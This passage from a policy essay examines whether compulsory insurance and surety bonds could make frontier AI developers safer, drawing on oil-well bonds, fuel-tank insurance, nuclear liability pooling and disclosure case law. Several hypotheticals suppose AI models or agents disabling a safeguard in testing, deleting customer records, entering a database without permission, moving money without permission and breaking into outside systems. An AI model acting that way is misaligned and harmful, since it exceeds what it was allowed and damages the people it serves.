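Trout finds four main distortions of this kind in frontier AI, one of which is the race for market share. He cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, roughly 150 per cent of its revenue, and argues that preventing rare catastrophes wins few customers. His evidence that companies neglect such work includes reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but a survey of opinion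 cannot show that competition caused the neglect.

Safety research also benefits rivals that did not pay for it. Suppose a $300 million project would save each of five developers $100 million in expected losses (these figures are invented). No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $500 million and so would have a reason to fund it.

Frontier AI developers share a reputation. Trout compares them to American nuclear operators, who all suffered from the public and regulatory reaction to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. A developer whose carelessness caused an AI disaster would bear only part of the damage to the industry. Even if every developer means well, the more of them there are, the more likely one is to wrongly judge a dangerous model safe and release it.

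Trout argues that founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and that the company most willing to rush ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Trout's employer underwrites AI risk and could gain business if governments required insurance, though he says that it did not fund the article.

### Whether large developers can already pay

Trout largely accepts the objection that the biggest developers have plenty of money. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and considers which developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. He thinks a loss that size would bankrupt many smaller start-ups, and is unsure about OpenAI. He concludes that a shortage of assets is not the main distortion in the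 industry, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work.

His figures for the start-ups are already out of date. He used a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI, but *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking money at nearly five times that. A company with such backing could probably raise $20 billion after an ordinary accident, but it might not be able to after a catastrophe, which could destroy the future profits that its valuation mainly rests on. Trout makes a similar point about start-ups whose main assets are software and staff who can leave.

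The $20 billion test is also based on what insurers can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Suppose the developer in the worked example bought a $20 billion policy whose premium depended on how careful it was. The precaution would save it $100 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses, less than the $300 million cost. It would need $40 billion of cover to break even. So the largest companies can already pay for the losses that insurers could cover, and the cover available to weaker companies may be too small to change their incentives much.

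The case for insuring a wealthy developer then rests on the other distortions, of which overconfidence supports it most. Suppose a developer could pay the full $100 billion but believed that the annual risk was 0.1 per cent when it was 1 per cent. It would value halving the risk at $50 million and refuse to spend $300 million to do so. An insurer that knew the true odds would offer a $500 million discount for doing so. But the developer would think the premium far too high and would not buy the policy unless it had to. The insurer would also need to know the odds better than the developer does. Trout concedes that insurers lack accident data too, and that they struggle with dangers nobody has thought of.

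The argument about shared research works only if one insurer or a few cooperating insurers cover most of the industry. Shared reputation is a weaker reason to involve an ordinary insurer, which pays claims but loses little directly if the public turns against AI. A mutual insurer would have more reason to protect the industry's reputation, because the developers would own it.

The incentive to race other developers is the hardest to correct through pricing. Trout acknowledges that fair premiums alone would leave a developer with the same tradeoff between safety and speed. He expects insurers to do more by setting minimum safety conditions, since they have no stake in which developer wins. But a developer that can pay its own losses can go uninsured if an insurer's conditions would slow it down, unless the law or its customers require insurance.

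## What compulsory bonds and insurance did in other industries

American law already requires some hazardous businesses, including oil drillers, petrol stations and nuclear power plants, to carry bonds or insurance. The evidence on the effects of these requirements is best for drillers and petrol stations, because in each case one state changed its rules on a known date and its neighbours did not.

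### Oil and gas wells in Texas

When a well stops producing, its owner should plug it with cement so that oil and salt water cannot leak into the groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so an owner about to close down may abandon the well. The state then has to plug the "orphan" well at public expense.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas made such bonds compulsory for oil and gas producers. An earlier version, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), describes the rules. Before 2002, a producer with four years of compliance could pay a $100 "Good Guy Fee" instead of posting a bond, and producers took this option in 76 per cent of licence renewals. The legislature abolished the option in June 2001. From March 2002, each producer needed a bond at its next annual licence renewal, although until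 2004 it could pay a steep fee instead.

The bond was for $2 per foot of well, or about $6,600 for a well of average depth, with cheaper blanket bonds for firms that had many wells. A safe firm with five wells might pay a surety $330 a year. A firm that looked likely to fail or pollute might pay $2,475 and have to post collateral.

Producers could not choose when the rule reached them, because the state set each firm's renewal month by the anniversary of its first licence application. Boomhower could therefore compare similar firms that renewed just before and just after the rule began. Boomhower estimates that the rule pushed 5 to 7 per cent of producers out of business within a year, on top of the about 10 per cent that would have left anyway. Among the smallest two-fifths of firms, the extra departures were roughly 10 per cent, while the largest fifth showed no clear change. Small producers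 also cut their output by about 5 per cent once they had bonds. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

Departing firms had been leaving about 16 orphan wells a month in total, and afterwards left about 3. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25 per cent, and blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69 per cent.

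These environmental results are less certain than the results on departures. Accidents and violations are too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower compared several years before the rule with several years after it, and other changes in Texas over that time could have affected the results. To check for this, he compared Texas with Louisiana. The share of departing firms that left orphan wells fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to Louisiana, almost exactly the fall in the Texas data alone. Blowouts fell by 51 per cent relative to Louisiana, compared with 66 per cent in a similar calculation for Texas alone.

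It is hard to credit the bond with even a 51 per cent fall in blowouts. In the 1990s, the smallest producers, which together pumped a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had only 40 per cent of the blowouts, so preventing every one of theirs would have cut the total by 40 per cent. Either the bond also reduced blowouts at larger firms, which hardly reacted to it in other ways, or part of the fall had another cause. The orphan-well result does not have this problem, because the smallest producers had almost all of the orphan wells.

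A bond can reduce harm by driving out careless firms or by making the remaining ones more careful. Boomhower's 2015 version separates the two. Violations per well fell by 19 per cent across all firms and by 16 per cent among those that stayed in business throughout, so most of the improvement came from firms changing how they worked. (The 2015 estimates are somewhat lower than the published ones.)

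The improvement was confined to small drillers. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports no meaningful change in violations by large drillers. This fits the judgment-proof model, since large drillers could already lose enough money to make them careful. It also limits how far the study applies to a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more like the large drillers than the small ones.

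### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations leak when their steel corrodes. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Private insurance was expensive, so many states set up funds that paid for clean-ups out of a tax on fuel. Owners typically paid these funds $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

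By the mid-1990s, Michigan's and Illinois's state funds for fuel tank leaks had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used data on about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks in Michigan with those in Illinois and Indiana, which also kept its fund.

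| Reported leaks per 100 facilities, yearly average | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from July 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −4.0 |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.4 |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.8 |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. That comes to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, a saving of about $400 million at $125,000 per clean-up.

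The insurers' prices give a plausible explanation. In 1997 one insurer charged $825 a year for a new three-tank system and $3,800 for a bare-steel system from 1975. Another refused to cover the older system at all. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more than a basic one, but at the prices on a later list, it would have saved its owner premiums with a present value of over $5,300 over 30 years. Years before new federal standards became binding on old tanks, some insurers were also rejecting tanks that fell short of them. When the standards became binding on old tanks at the end of 1998, many stations in Illinois closed at once. There was no such rush in Michigan, presumably because owners there had already dealt with their worst tanks.

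The study compares private premiums that depended on the tank's condition with a flat, subsidised fee. The result supports the prediction that insurance makes policyholders more careful when the insurer can see precautions and charge less for them. Because all three states required cover throughout the study, it provides little evidence on whether having cover is better than having none.

The study has other weaknesses. Only one state changed its system, and the paper's margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for an unrelated event in Michigan. Michigan also started with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve, although its rate then dropped below that of Illinois in most years. Privately insured owners also had a new reason to hide leaks, because one insurer raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent after each leak. Yin and colleagues doubt that many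 did. Inspectors test the soil whenever an owner removes a tank, buyers usually test it before a sale, and the federal penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day.

The state funds could refuse to pay if an owner had broken the technical rules. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers he had heard that some funds did not use this power, partly because refusing would leave the pollution in the ground. A government that guaranteed an AI developer's conduct would be under the same pressure to pay the victims of an accident, however badly the developer had behaved. A private insurer can refuse more easily, but then the victims may get nothing.

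Fines and direct orders had worked less well on small tank owners. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and ignore orders to manage their risks.

### Bonds that were too small

The clearest record of bonds failing also comes from the oil industry. Companies that drill on federal land must post a bond with the Bureau of Land Management. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, applied that figure to the 89,350 wells on federal land in 2022. If plugging and restoring a well costs $35,000, the group's low estimate, the bonds would pay for about 6 per cent of the work. (Public Citizen's table gives 6.5 per cent, apparently because the group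 divided the value of the bonds by the shortfall instead of the full cost.) At the group's highest estimate, they would pay for about 1 per cent.

The bonds had become so small mainly because the government did not raise the minimums for about sixty years, even for inflation. The original minimum for a single lease was $10,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). It is now $150,000, or $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. At $35,000 a well, the statewide bond would still cover the cleanup of only 14 wells, though the bureau can demand more from operators with a history of violations.

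States have similar problems. A report for the New Mexico Legislature found that the state had authority to plug about 700 abandoned wells and would probably have to plug another 1,400. More than 3,000 others produced so little that their expected clean-up costs far exceeded their future revenue. The state had plugged only about 1,000 wells in twenty years.

Texas's bonds were also far smaller than the damage from a bad spill, yet they seem to have worked, perhaps because they were not small compared with the duty they secured. The state estimated that plugging cost $2 a foot, the same as the basic bond, so a producer that abandoned a well saved roughly what its surety would have to pay and then try to recover from it. A federal operator that abandoned a $35,000 job risked $2,122. An AI developer's gain from breaking its promise could outgrow its bond in the same way if the value of an early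 release rises, and a sum fixed by statute could be out of date within a few years instead of sixty.

Companies can also avoid the duty to plug a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, traced hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Owners were especially likely to sell low-earning wells, and to sell them to low-earning firms. The new owners got similar amounts of oil and gas from the wells but were less likely to plug them. Part of that gap may reflect which wells came up for sale, but the pattern is consistent with firms moving liabilities to companies that could not pay. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes fossil fuel companies' long-running efforts to dodge, delay or abandon clean-up duties, and regulators' efforts to stop them. A bond on an AI model would need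 a safeguard against similar transfers, such as a rule that no one may take over the model without replacing the bond.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Regulators can observe thousands of wells and fuel tanks, and a leak from one of them is rarely a catastrophe. Nuclear power has very few accidents, but the losses can be enormous. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with those losses in layers.

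| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies from which the operator must buy cover for each site |
| The next $15 billion or so | Every operator of a large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent if needed |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to provide more compensation |

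The second layer works by charging premiums after the accident. Suppose a reactor causes $10 billion of damage. The insurance pool pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, at about $100 million per reactor. No owner pays more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, so the money would take about four years to arrive. The maximum contribution rises with inflation every five years and last rose in 2023.

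Together the two layers provide about $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. Private insurers alone could not have provided that much. In 1957 they offered $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with the industry's own contributions.

The Act also simplifies claims. The operator's cover pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and after a serious enough release the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

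Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who visit plants and recommend changes, and it adjusts premiums according to each plant's record. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures the utilities' own property, also sends inspectors. After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff and visiting engineers from other companies evaluate each plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

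It is hard to say how much safer any of this has made nuclear power, because every commercial reactor is insured, which leaves no uninsured group to compare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants and can shut them down. Insurers had been covering reactors for more than twenty years when Three Mile Island's core partly melted in 1979. They paid about $70 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, and the second layer of coverage has never paid anything.

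In theory, the second layer gives an operator only a weak reason to look after its own reactor. An operator with one reactor bears about 1 per cent of the shared cost of an accident there, the same amount it would owe for an accident at any other company's reactor. The layer does give every operator a financial reason to want the others inspected, which may be why the industry tolerates visits from competitors' engineers. A pool of five AI developers would spread losses less thinly, with each bearing a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, but each would also have to let rivals' experts see how it works.

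### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers the costs of computer break-ins, such as recovering data, notifying customers and sometimes paying a ransom. Insurers have sold it since the late 1990s, mostly to companies that are not legally required to buy it. It is the least encouraging precedent for AI, and also one of the closest, because the insured technology is software.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find that cyber insurance has done little to improve policyholders' security. Unlike in Michigan, there was no otherwise similar group of companies without access to the insurance, so their evidence can't rule out that security would have been even worse without it. But if cyber insurers had been as effective as fuel tank insurers, some sign of it should have appeared after more than two decades.

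A tank insurer can learn most of what it needs from the tank's age, material and leak record. But a cyber insurer usually sends the applicant a questionnaire, and the answers may show that a company has bought security software but not whether its staff installed it on every machine or read its warnings. An insurer that asked for a thorough inspection could also lose the customer to a competitor with a shorter form. After a break-in, lawyers may restrict who sees the investigator's report, so the insurer learns less from the claim.

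Cyber threats also adapt to precautions, because attackers look for other ways into a network, whereas the groundwater around a tank does not adapt to a better lining. When ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, insurers raised their prices and began to require measures such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. These requirements came only after heavy losses, and an insurer of catastrophic AI risks would need to set its requirements before such losses occurred.

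### The argument over insurers as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about which of these cases is typical. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of a regulator's work because they have to estimate how likely harm is and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Trout lists evidence for this view, including insurers that enforce private safety codes, audit their customers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

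Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, are sceptical. Trout's examples from their side include insurers underpricing risks to win market share, failing to coordinate with each other, and pushing customers into paperwork that reduces liability without reducing harm. Neither side denies that insurance sometimes makes firms safer, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

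An insurer can make a dangerous customer safer or charge a premium that covers the danger. Charging the premium is often easier, and the insurer can profit from it indefinitely. If one insurer spends money finding out which precautions work, its competitors can copy the answer for free. These are good reasons to doubt that Ben-Shahar and Logue's account holds in every market.

The fuel-tank study is strong evidence for their account in one market, but the insurers there worked alongside government regulation. Federal law required the insurance, set technical standards for tanks and punished owners who hid leaks, and state inspectors visited 30 to 40 per cent of Michigan's facilities each year. In Texas, the state wrote the bond's terms, recorded violations that sureties could consult, and could refuse to renew a licence. Both cases suggest that private guarantors can make existing regulation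 work better, but they provide much less support for using guarantors in place of a regulator.

### Conditions that frontier AI lacks

The Texas and Michigan schemes had three advantages that frontier AI mostly lacks. The first was that losses happened regularly. Michigan had more than a thousand leaks a year before the change, enough for an insurer to learn how much riskier an old steel tank is than a new fibreglass one. AI models cause plenty of minor failures, but no developer has yet had a catastrophe for insurers to learn from, and minor failures may be a poor guide to the risk of one. Knowing how often chatbots give customers wrong answers, for example, would not help an insurer much in estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

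The guarantors could keep using what they had learned because the technology was stable. A tank lasts for decades, and data on tanks from 1975 was still useful in 1997. Frontier developers, however, replace their main models within months, and each new model can do things the last one could not. An insurer might therefore learn least from past claims about the newest and most capable models, which are the ones it most needs to understand.

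The guarantors could also easily check whether precautions had been taken, such as whether a tank had a double wall or a well had been plugged. A surety can just as easily confirm that an AI developer hired an auditor or gave an outside evaluator access before a release. It has much more difficulty judging whether the tests would have found a dangerous capability, or whether a safeguard will hold against people who spend months trying to get around it.

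The three conditions do not seem equally important. Cyber insurers have achieved little despite having frequent losses to learn from, so claims data is not enough when precautions are hard to see and attackers adapt. Nuclear insurers have had hardly any large claims, but they can send engineers to inspect equipment, and reactor designs change slowly. If nuclear insurance has helped at all, it has helped through inspection. For frontier AI, improving insurers' access to developers' models and staff is therefore more promising than waiting for enough accidents to price the risk.

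AI has one advantage over oil drilling in that it has few frontier developers. Texas had thousands of producers, and a surety could spend little time on a firm paying $330 a year. A guarantor with five customers and premiums in the millions could afford to keep engineers at each company. But losing one customer would seriously hurt such a guarantor, and a developer that disliked the engineers' questions could use that as leverage.

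## Who must tell the guarantor about known failures

Even a guarantor with engineers in a developer's offices would depend on others to tell it about past failures. The law helps by imposing a duty of disclosure, which requires one party to volunteer important facts to the guarantor. In insurance that party is the buyer, while for a surety bond it is mainly the obligee, who has to reveal much less.

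The two rules differ because the loss from a refusal to pay falls on different parties. When an insurer refuses because the buyer hid something, the buyer loses cover it obtained by keeping quiet, but when a surety refuses, the obligee bears the loss. Courts therefore ask what the obligee knew, and generally do not let the surety refuse to pay on the ground that the principal deceived it.

### What a buyer must tell an insurer

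The insurance rule comes from *Carter v Boehm*, which Lord Mansfield decided in the Court of King's Bench in London in 1766. The policy would pay the governor of Fort Marlborough, an East India Company trading post in Sumatra, £10,000 if a foreign enemy took the fort within a year. His brother bought the policy in May 1760 from an underwriter, Charles Boehm. The French had captured the fort the month before, but the voyage to London took six to eight months, so neither the brother nor Boehm could have known.

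Boehm refused to pay because the governor had kept quiet about two letters. In one, according to the historian Pearson's account of the case, *Carter v Boehm*, the governor had told the Company that the fort could not hold out against the French. The other, which he had received, warned that the French had planned to attack the fort in 1758 and then dropped the idea.

Mansfield agreed that a policy is void if the buyer suppresses a fact needed to work out the odds, even by mistake. In a passage that the legal research company Alexi reproduces, he explained that such facts "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", so the underwriter has to trust the buyer. But a buyer may stay silent about anything the underwriter knows, ought to know or has waived hearing about. The governor's lawyers argued that every merchant on the London exchange knew how weak the fort was. A jury of merchants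 had found for the governor's side, and Mansfield refused Boehm a new trial.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not need to tell its insurer about a widely reported incident, but this exemption would not cover an unpublished test in which its model had disabled a safeguard.

Britain's *Insurance Act 2015* keeps this duty for businesses but makes the consequences of breaking it less drastic. Before buying a policy, a business must make "a fair presentation of the risk". It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence such an insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms.

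Under the Act, a company is treated as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. It ought to know whatever a reasonable search would have revealed. A manager who suspected a problem and deliberately avoided confirming it counts as knowing about it. The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible, so a developer would not meet this requirement by burying one alarming result in 50,000 pages of test logs.

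An insurer used to have a single remedy, which was to treat the policy as if it had never existed. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* describe a new system of proportionate remedies. The insurer must first show that, had it known the truth, it would have refused the business or offered different terms. If it can also show that the buyer acted deliberately or recklessly, it may refuse every claim and keep the premium. For an honest or merely careless omission, the result depends on what the insurer would have done:

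- If it would have refused the business, it may refuse all claims but must return the premium.
- If it would have added an exclusion, the policy applies as though the exclusion were there.
- If it would have charged more, it may reduce each claim in proportion.

In the earlier example, the developer whose model wiped a hospital's billing records had paid a $300,000 premium, and its insurer owed $5 million of the hospital's $6 million. Suppose the developer had carelessly not told the insurer that an earlier model once deleted another customer's files, and that the insurer would have charged $500,000 if it had known. The developer paid 60 per cent of the proper premium, so the insurer would pay 60 per cent of the $5 million, or $3 million.

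The British duty applies before the contract begins, and again at renewal, since a renewal is normally a new contract. If the parties amend a policy partway through, the buyer must disclose only changes in the risk that are relevant to the amendment. A developer that discovered a serious failure in March could therefore wait until its December renewal to mention it, unless the policy required earlier notice. An insurer covering models that change every few months would want such a term.

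California gives the insurer a stronger remedy. Its Insurance Code requires each party to disclose, in good faith, all the facts it knows that are material, or that it believes are material, and that the other party has no means of finding out. Section 331 lets the insurer rescind the policy, cancelling it from the start, for concealment "whether intentional or unintentional". In *Mitchell v. United National Insurance* (2005), the California Court of Appeal allowed an insurer to rescind a fire policy because of a negligent or unintentional misstatement in the application. The careless developer in the example would receive $3 million in Britain but could receive nothing in California. Insurers do not rescind lightly, though. vLex's *Rescission of Insurance Policies* warns that rescinding without enough evidence may expose them to tort claims.

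The California wording is less demanding in one respect, because it covers facts the buyer knows and does not mention a reasonable search. A developer that never investigated a strange result would have less to disclose.

Many other American states require less disclosure from the buyer, except in marine insurance. The insurer has to ask its questions on an application form, and a buyer's silence about something it wasn't asked generally matters only if the buyer meant to deceive the insurer. An insurer selling to AI developers across the country should therefore ask directly about past breaches and failed tests rather than rely on the buyer's duty to volunteer them.

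### What an obligee must tell a surety

In *Railton v Mathews and Leonard and Another* (1844), a Bristol firm wanted security for the honesty of its Glasgow agent, George Hickes, who offered his brother and a man named Railton as sureties. The firm knew that Hickes had already taken its money for himself, but it sent the bond to Glasgow for signature without telling the sureties.

When the firm later tried to enforce the bond, Railton sued to escape it. The trial judge told the jury that the firm's silence counted against it only if it was wilful and meant to gain an advantage. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the firm's motive was irrelevant if it knew of circumstances that were material to the surety and did not pass them on.

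The Court of Appeal in England reached the same result in *London General Omnibus Co Ltd v Holloway* (1912). Lee, an employee who handled a bus company's money, had already stolen some of it. The company nevertheless asked him to obtain a bond, and his relative Holloway gave one without hearing about the theft. Lee stole again, and the company could not recover from Holloway. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams said that a creditor must reveal "every fact which under the circumstances the surety would expect not to exist". A creditor who says nothing implies that there is no such fact.

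This test requires less disclosure than the insurance duty does. Suppose a builder finished its last project for an owner two weeks late. An insurer might well want to know, because the delay could change the premium. But a surety expects builders to run late now and then, so the owner need not mention it. If the owner knew that the builder had falsified safety certificates on that project, the owner would have to tell the surety.

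In *Guardian Fire & Life Assurance Co. v. Thompson* (1885), the Supreme Court of California released the sureties on a bond that an insurance company had taken for its local agent, Thompson. He had previously defrauded the company of $2,000 in premiums, and its general agent knew it. The court adopted the rule that anyone who takes a bond for the "future good conduct" of an existing agent must tell the surety about known criminal misconduct in the same job. It also quoted an Ohio decision, *Dinsmore v. Tidball*, which reasoned that an employer who keeps an agent on is presenting him as someone to trust.

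That reasoning works only if the surety knows about the earlier relationship. In 1914 the Supreme Court of New Hampshire rejected a similar defence because the sureties had not known that the agent had worked for the company before, and so could not have been reassured by it.

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter with sureties in the 1870s. Sureties for a life insurance agent complained that the company had hidden his debts to it and an arrangement to repay them from his commissions. The Court found their defence inadequate because they had not alleged that the company misled them, that they had asked it anything, or that it had a chance to tell them. A surety that wants to rely on the obligee's silence is much safer if it has asked a question first.

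### Telling misconduct from an ordinary debt or mistake

An employee may owe an employer money because of theft, poor bookkeeping or an advance. The judges in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Confederation Life Association v. Borden* disagreed about how much the difference matters. Brown, an agent in Nova Scotia, already owed the association money when it required a $1,000 bond from him in 1898. Two years later he failed to hand over money he had collected, and the association claimed $1,262.75. His sureties objected that it had not told them about the earlier debt.

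The majority held the sureties liable. Justice Killam wrote that an obligee need not always disclose an earlier debt, and the sureties had not proved that the association concealed anything. Justice Girouard, dissenting, relied heavily on *Railton* and distinguished a person's solvency from his honesty. Someone who guarantees a bank loan should expect the borrower to be short of money, but someone who guarantees an employee's honesty expects that the employer is not trusting a man it knows to be dishonest. He saw the association's arrangement with Brown as evidence of past wrongdoing, while the majority saw advances that an agent had yet to repay.

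In *Atlantic & Pacific Telegraph Co. v. Barnes* (1876), the New York Court of Appeals also resolved the uncertainty against the sureties. About a month after the bond began, a telegraph company learned that its employee had failed to account for a small amount. It kept him on without telling the sureties, and the shortage grew. The court made the sureties pay because nobody had proved that the first shortage was dishonest. The employee might have been ill or away.

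An 1895 New York Supreme Court decision makes it risky for an obligee to rely on its own charitable view of the facts. The president of a company knew that its agents had defaulted on considerable sums. The court said that it did not matter whether he thought the agents were honest, and that the new sureties were entitled to the facts and could judge for themselves.

AI failures would often be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a customer finds that a developer's agent entered a payroll database it had no permission to use, and the developer blames a wrongly configured password. The customer may believe the explanation, but if it is about to accept a bond on the developer's future conduct, it should still tell the surety about the incident. A court might later see the incident differently, and telling the surety would take only a short email.

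### American and English limits on the obligee's duty

The *Restatement of Security* (1941), from the same series as the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, set out a general version of the obligee's duty. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Camp v. First Fin. Fed. Sav. & Loan Ass'n* (1989) quotes and adopts it. The surety has a defence if, before it undertook its obligation, the obligee:

- knew facts that materially increased the risk beyond what it had reason to believe the surety meant to take on;
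- had reason to believe that the surety did not know them; and
- had a reasonable opportunity to pass them on, but failed to do so.

The surety must in fact have been ignorant of them too. The obligee does not have to investigate on the surety's behalf.

The American Law Institute's third Restatement, *Suretyship and Guaranty*, has since replaced this part of the 1941 text. Section 12 of the new text keeps essentially the same conditions and treats the obligee's silence as a material misrepresentation. A surety that issued a bond because of such a misrepresentation can avoid it.

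A Restatement does not bind a court until the court adopts it, and Ohio recently declined to do so. Raymond Schneider had guaranteed a debt of more than $75 million for a group of nursing homes. He owned half of some of the borrowing companies, and his business partner ran them. In *Huntington Natl. Bank v. Schneider* (2023), the Ohio First District Court of Appeals found evidence that the bank had known about trouble at the partner's other companies and had not told Schneider. Some facilities were short of cash and were holding back cheques, with $747,000 outstanding. The appeal court thought the bank's failure to tell Schneider could give him a defence.

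The Ohio Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2025. According to a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, *Ohio Supreme Court clarifies no duty to disclose "increased risk" to sureties*, a lender in an arm's-length credit deal has no duty to tell the surety about increased risk unless the parties have a relationship of "special trust or confidence".

English law also limits what a lender must tell a surety. *Hamilton v Watson* (1845) confined the duty to things a surety would not naturally expect in the dealings between creditor and debtor, so a bank did not have to volunteer that the borrower might use a new loan to pay off an old one. The Court of Appeal has more recently confirmed that approach, as the barristers' chambers XXIV explain in *Court of Appeal reins back on extent of disclosure*.

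A bond on an AI developer's conduct resembles the guarantee of Thompson's honesty more than Schneider's guarantee of a loan. The surety would be relying on the developer's behavior and would hope not to find a record of broken safety promises. *Dinsmore v. Tidball* was an Ohio case about honesty, and the 2025 ruling on credit transactions does not obviously displace it. But an Ohio customer or regulator could cite the 2025 ruling, so a surety there should not depend on *Dinsmore* and should make full disclosure by the obligee a condition of the bond.

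### Failures the obligee discovers later

The cases so far mostly concern what the obligee knew at the start, but *Phillips v Foxall* (1872) deals with an employer who takes a bond in good faith and later catches the employee stealing. If the employer keeps the employee on without the surety's consent, the surety does not have to pay for later thefts. A 1955 Sri Lankan judgment, published on LawNet, quotes the rule along with its reason, which is that the employer could have dismissed the thief at once and without notice but chose to go on trusting him at the surety's expense.

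The surety still owes whatever the employee stole before the discovery. In the Nova Scotia case, Justice Killam similarly wrote that even if the association had learned of Brown's defaults earlier in July 1900 than it admitted, this would have reduced the amount the sureties owed without cancelling the bond. He also distinguished knowledge from suspicion, since a bounced cheque arriving at the association's office did not by itself prove that Brown had kept money he had received.

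In *Sumitomo Bank v. Iwasaki* (1968), the California Supreme Court extended the obligee's duty to disclose for continuing guarantees of credit. It held that the duty arises again each time the creditor lends more money under the guarantee. The creditor can choose whether to make each new loan, so it must tell the surety what it has learned since the last one.

These rules would not suit a multi-year AI bond well. A customer that discovers a breach can usually stop using the developer's models, much as an employer can dismiss an employee who steals. A regulator might lack the power to shut down the developer, or might not want to use it over a single breach. A more practical arrangement, based on the *Sumitomo* rule, would have the regulator send the surety any new information before approving each model under the bond. The bond could also require notice within 30 days of discovering a breach,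 and reduce the regulator's claim only by the harm caused by late notice.

### Fidelity policies that end on discovery

Insurers that cover employee dishonesty have long preferred written questions and conditions to these general rules. An 1881 Scottish case, published by BAILII, describes a printed form with questions for the employer and the employee. Their answers became part of the guarantee. In 1921 a Canadian company insured the "good conduct" of Thomas Hayes, the secretary of Halifax's housing commission, for one year. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, the contract was based on the commission's written statements.

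One older policy, reproduced by the legal database i-law, was much harsher than the rule in *Phillips v Foxall*. The policy became void, and the employer forfeited all its premiums, if the employer kept an employee on after discovering any fraud or dishonesty. The same happened if the employer suppressed a fact that affected the risk, or if the facts stopped matching the employer's answers and the insurer had not agreed to the change.

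Modern policies usually end cover only for the dishonest employee. Cover stops as soon as a manager who was not part of the scheme learns of the dishonesty, which may include acts from before the employee joined. Losses before then remain covered, as do losses that other employees cause.

The termination clause is stricter than the *Phillips* rule in one way. It ends cover automatically and leaves the employer to persuade the insurer to restore it, whereas under *Phillips* the employer can keep its protection if the surety knows about the theft and consents. The clause gives the employer a strong reason to remove a thief, but also some reason not to look too closely at a valuable employee.

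If a policy covered an AI agent the way it covers a cashier, a deployer that caught the agent moving money without permission would have to withdraw it or run it uninsured. The policy would also need to specify whether other copies of the agent lose their cover.

### When the principal lies to the surety

Suppose a state requires a $10 million bond before a developer may release a new model. The surety asks whether any of the developer's models has ever broken into an outside system. The developer knows that one has, but says no. The state, unaware of the break-in or the lie, accepts the bond and allows the release. The developer then breaks the bonded promise, giving the state a valid claim for $6 million.

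The surety would generally have to pay. Under section 12 of the third Restatement, the principal's lie does not excuse the surety from paying an obligee that acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the lie, and either gave value for the bond or materially relied on it. The state relied on the bond when it allowed the release. The surety can then pursue the developer under the indemnity agreement and for fraud.

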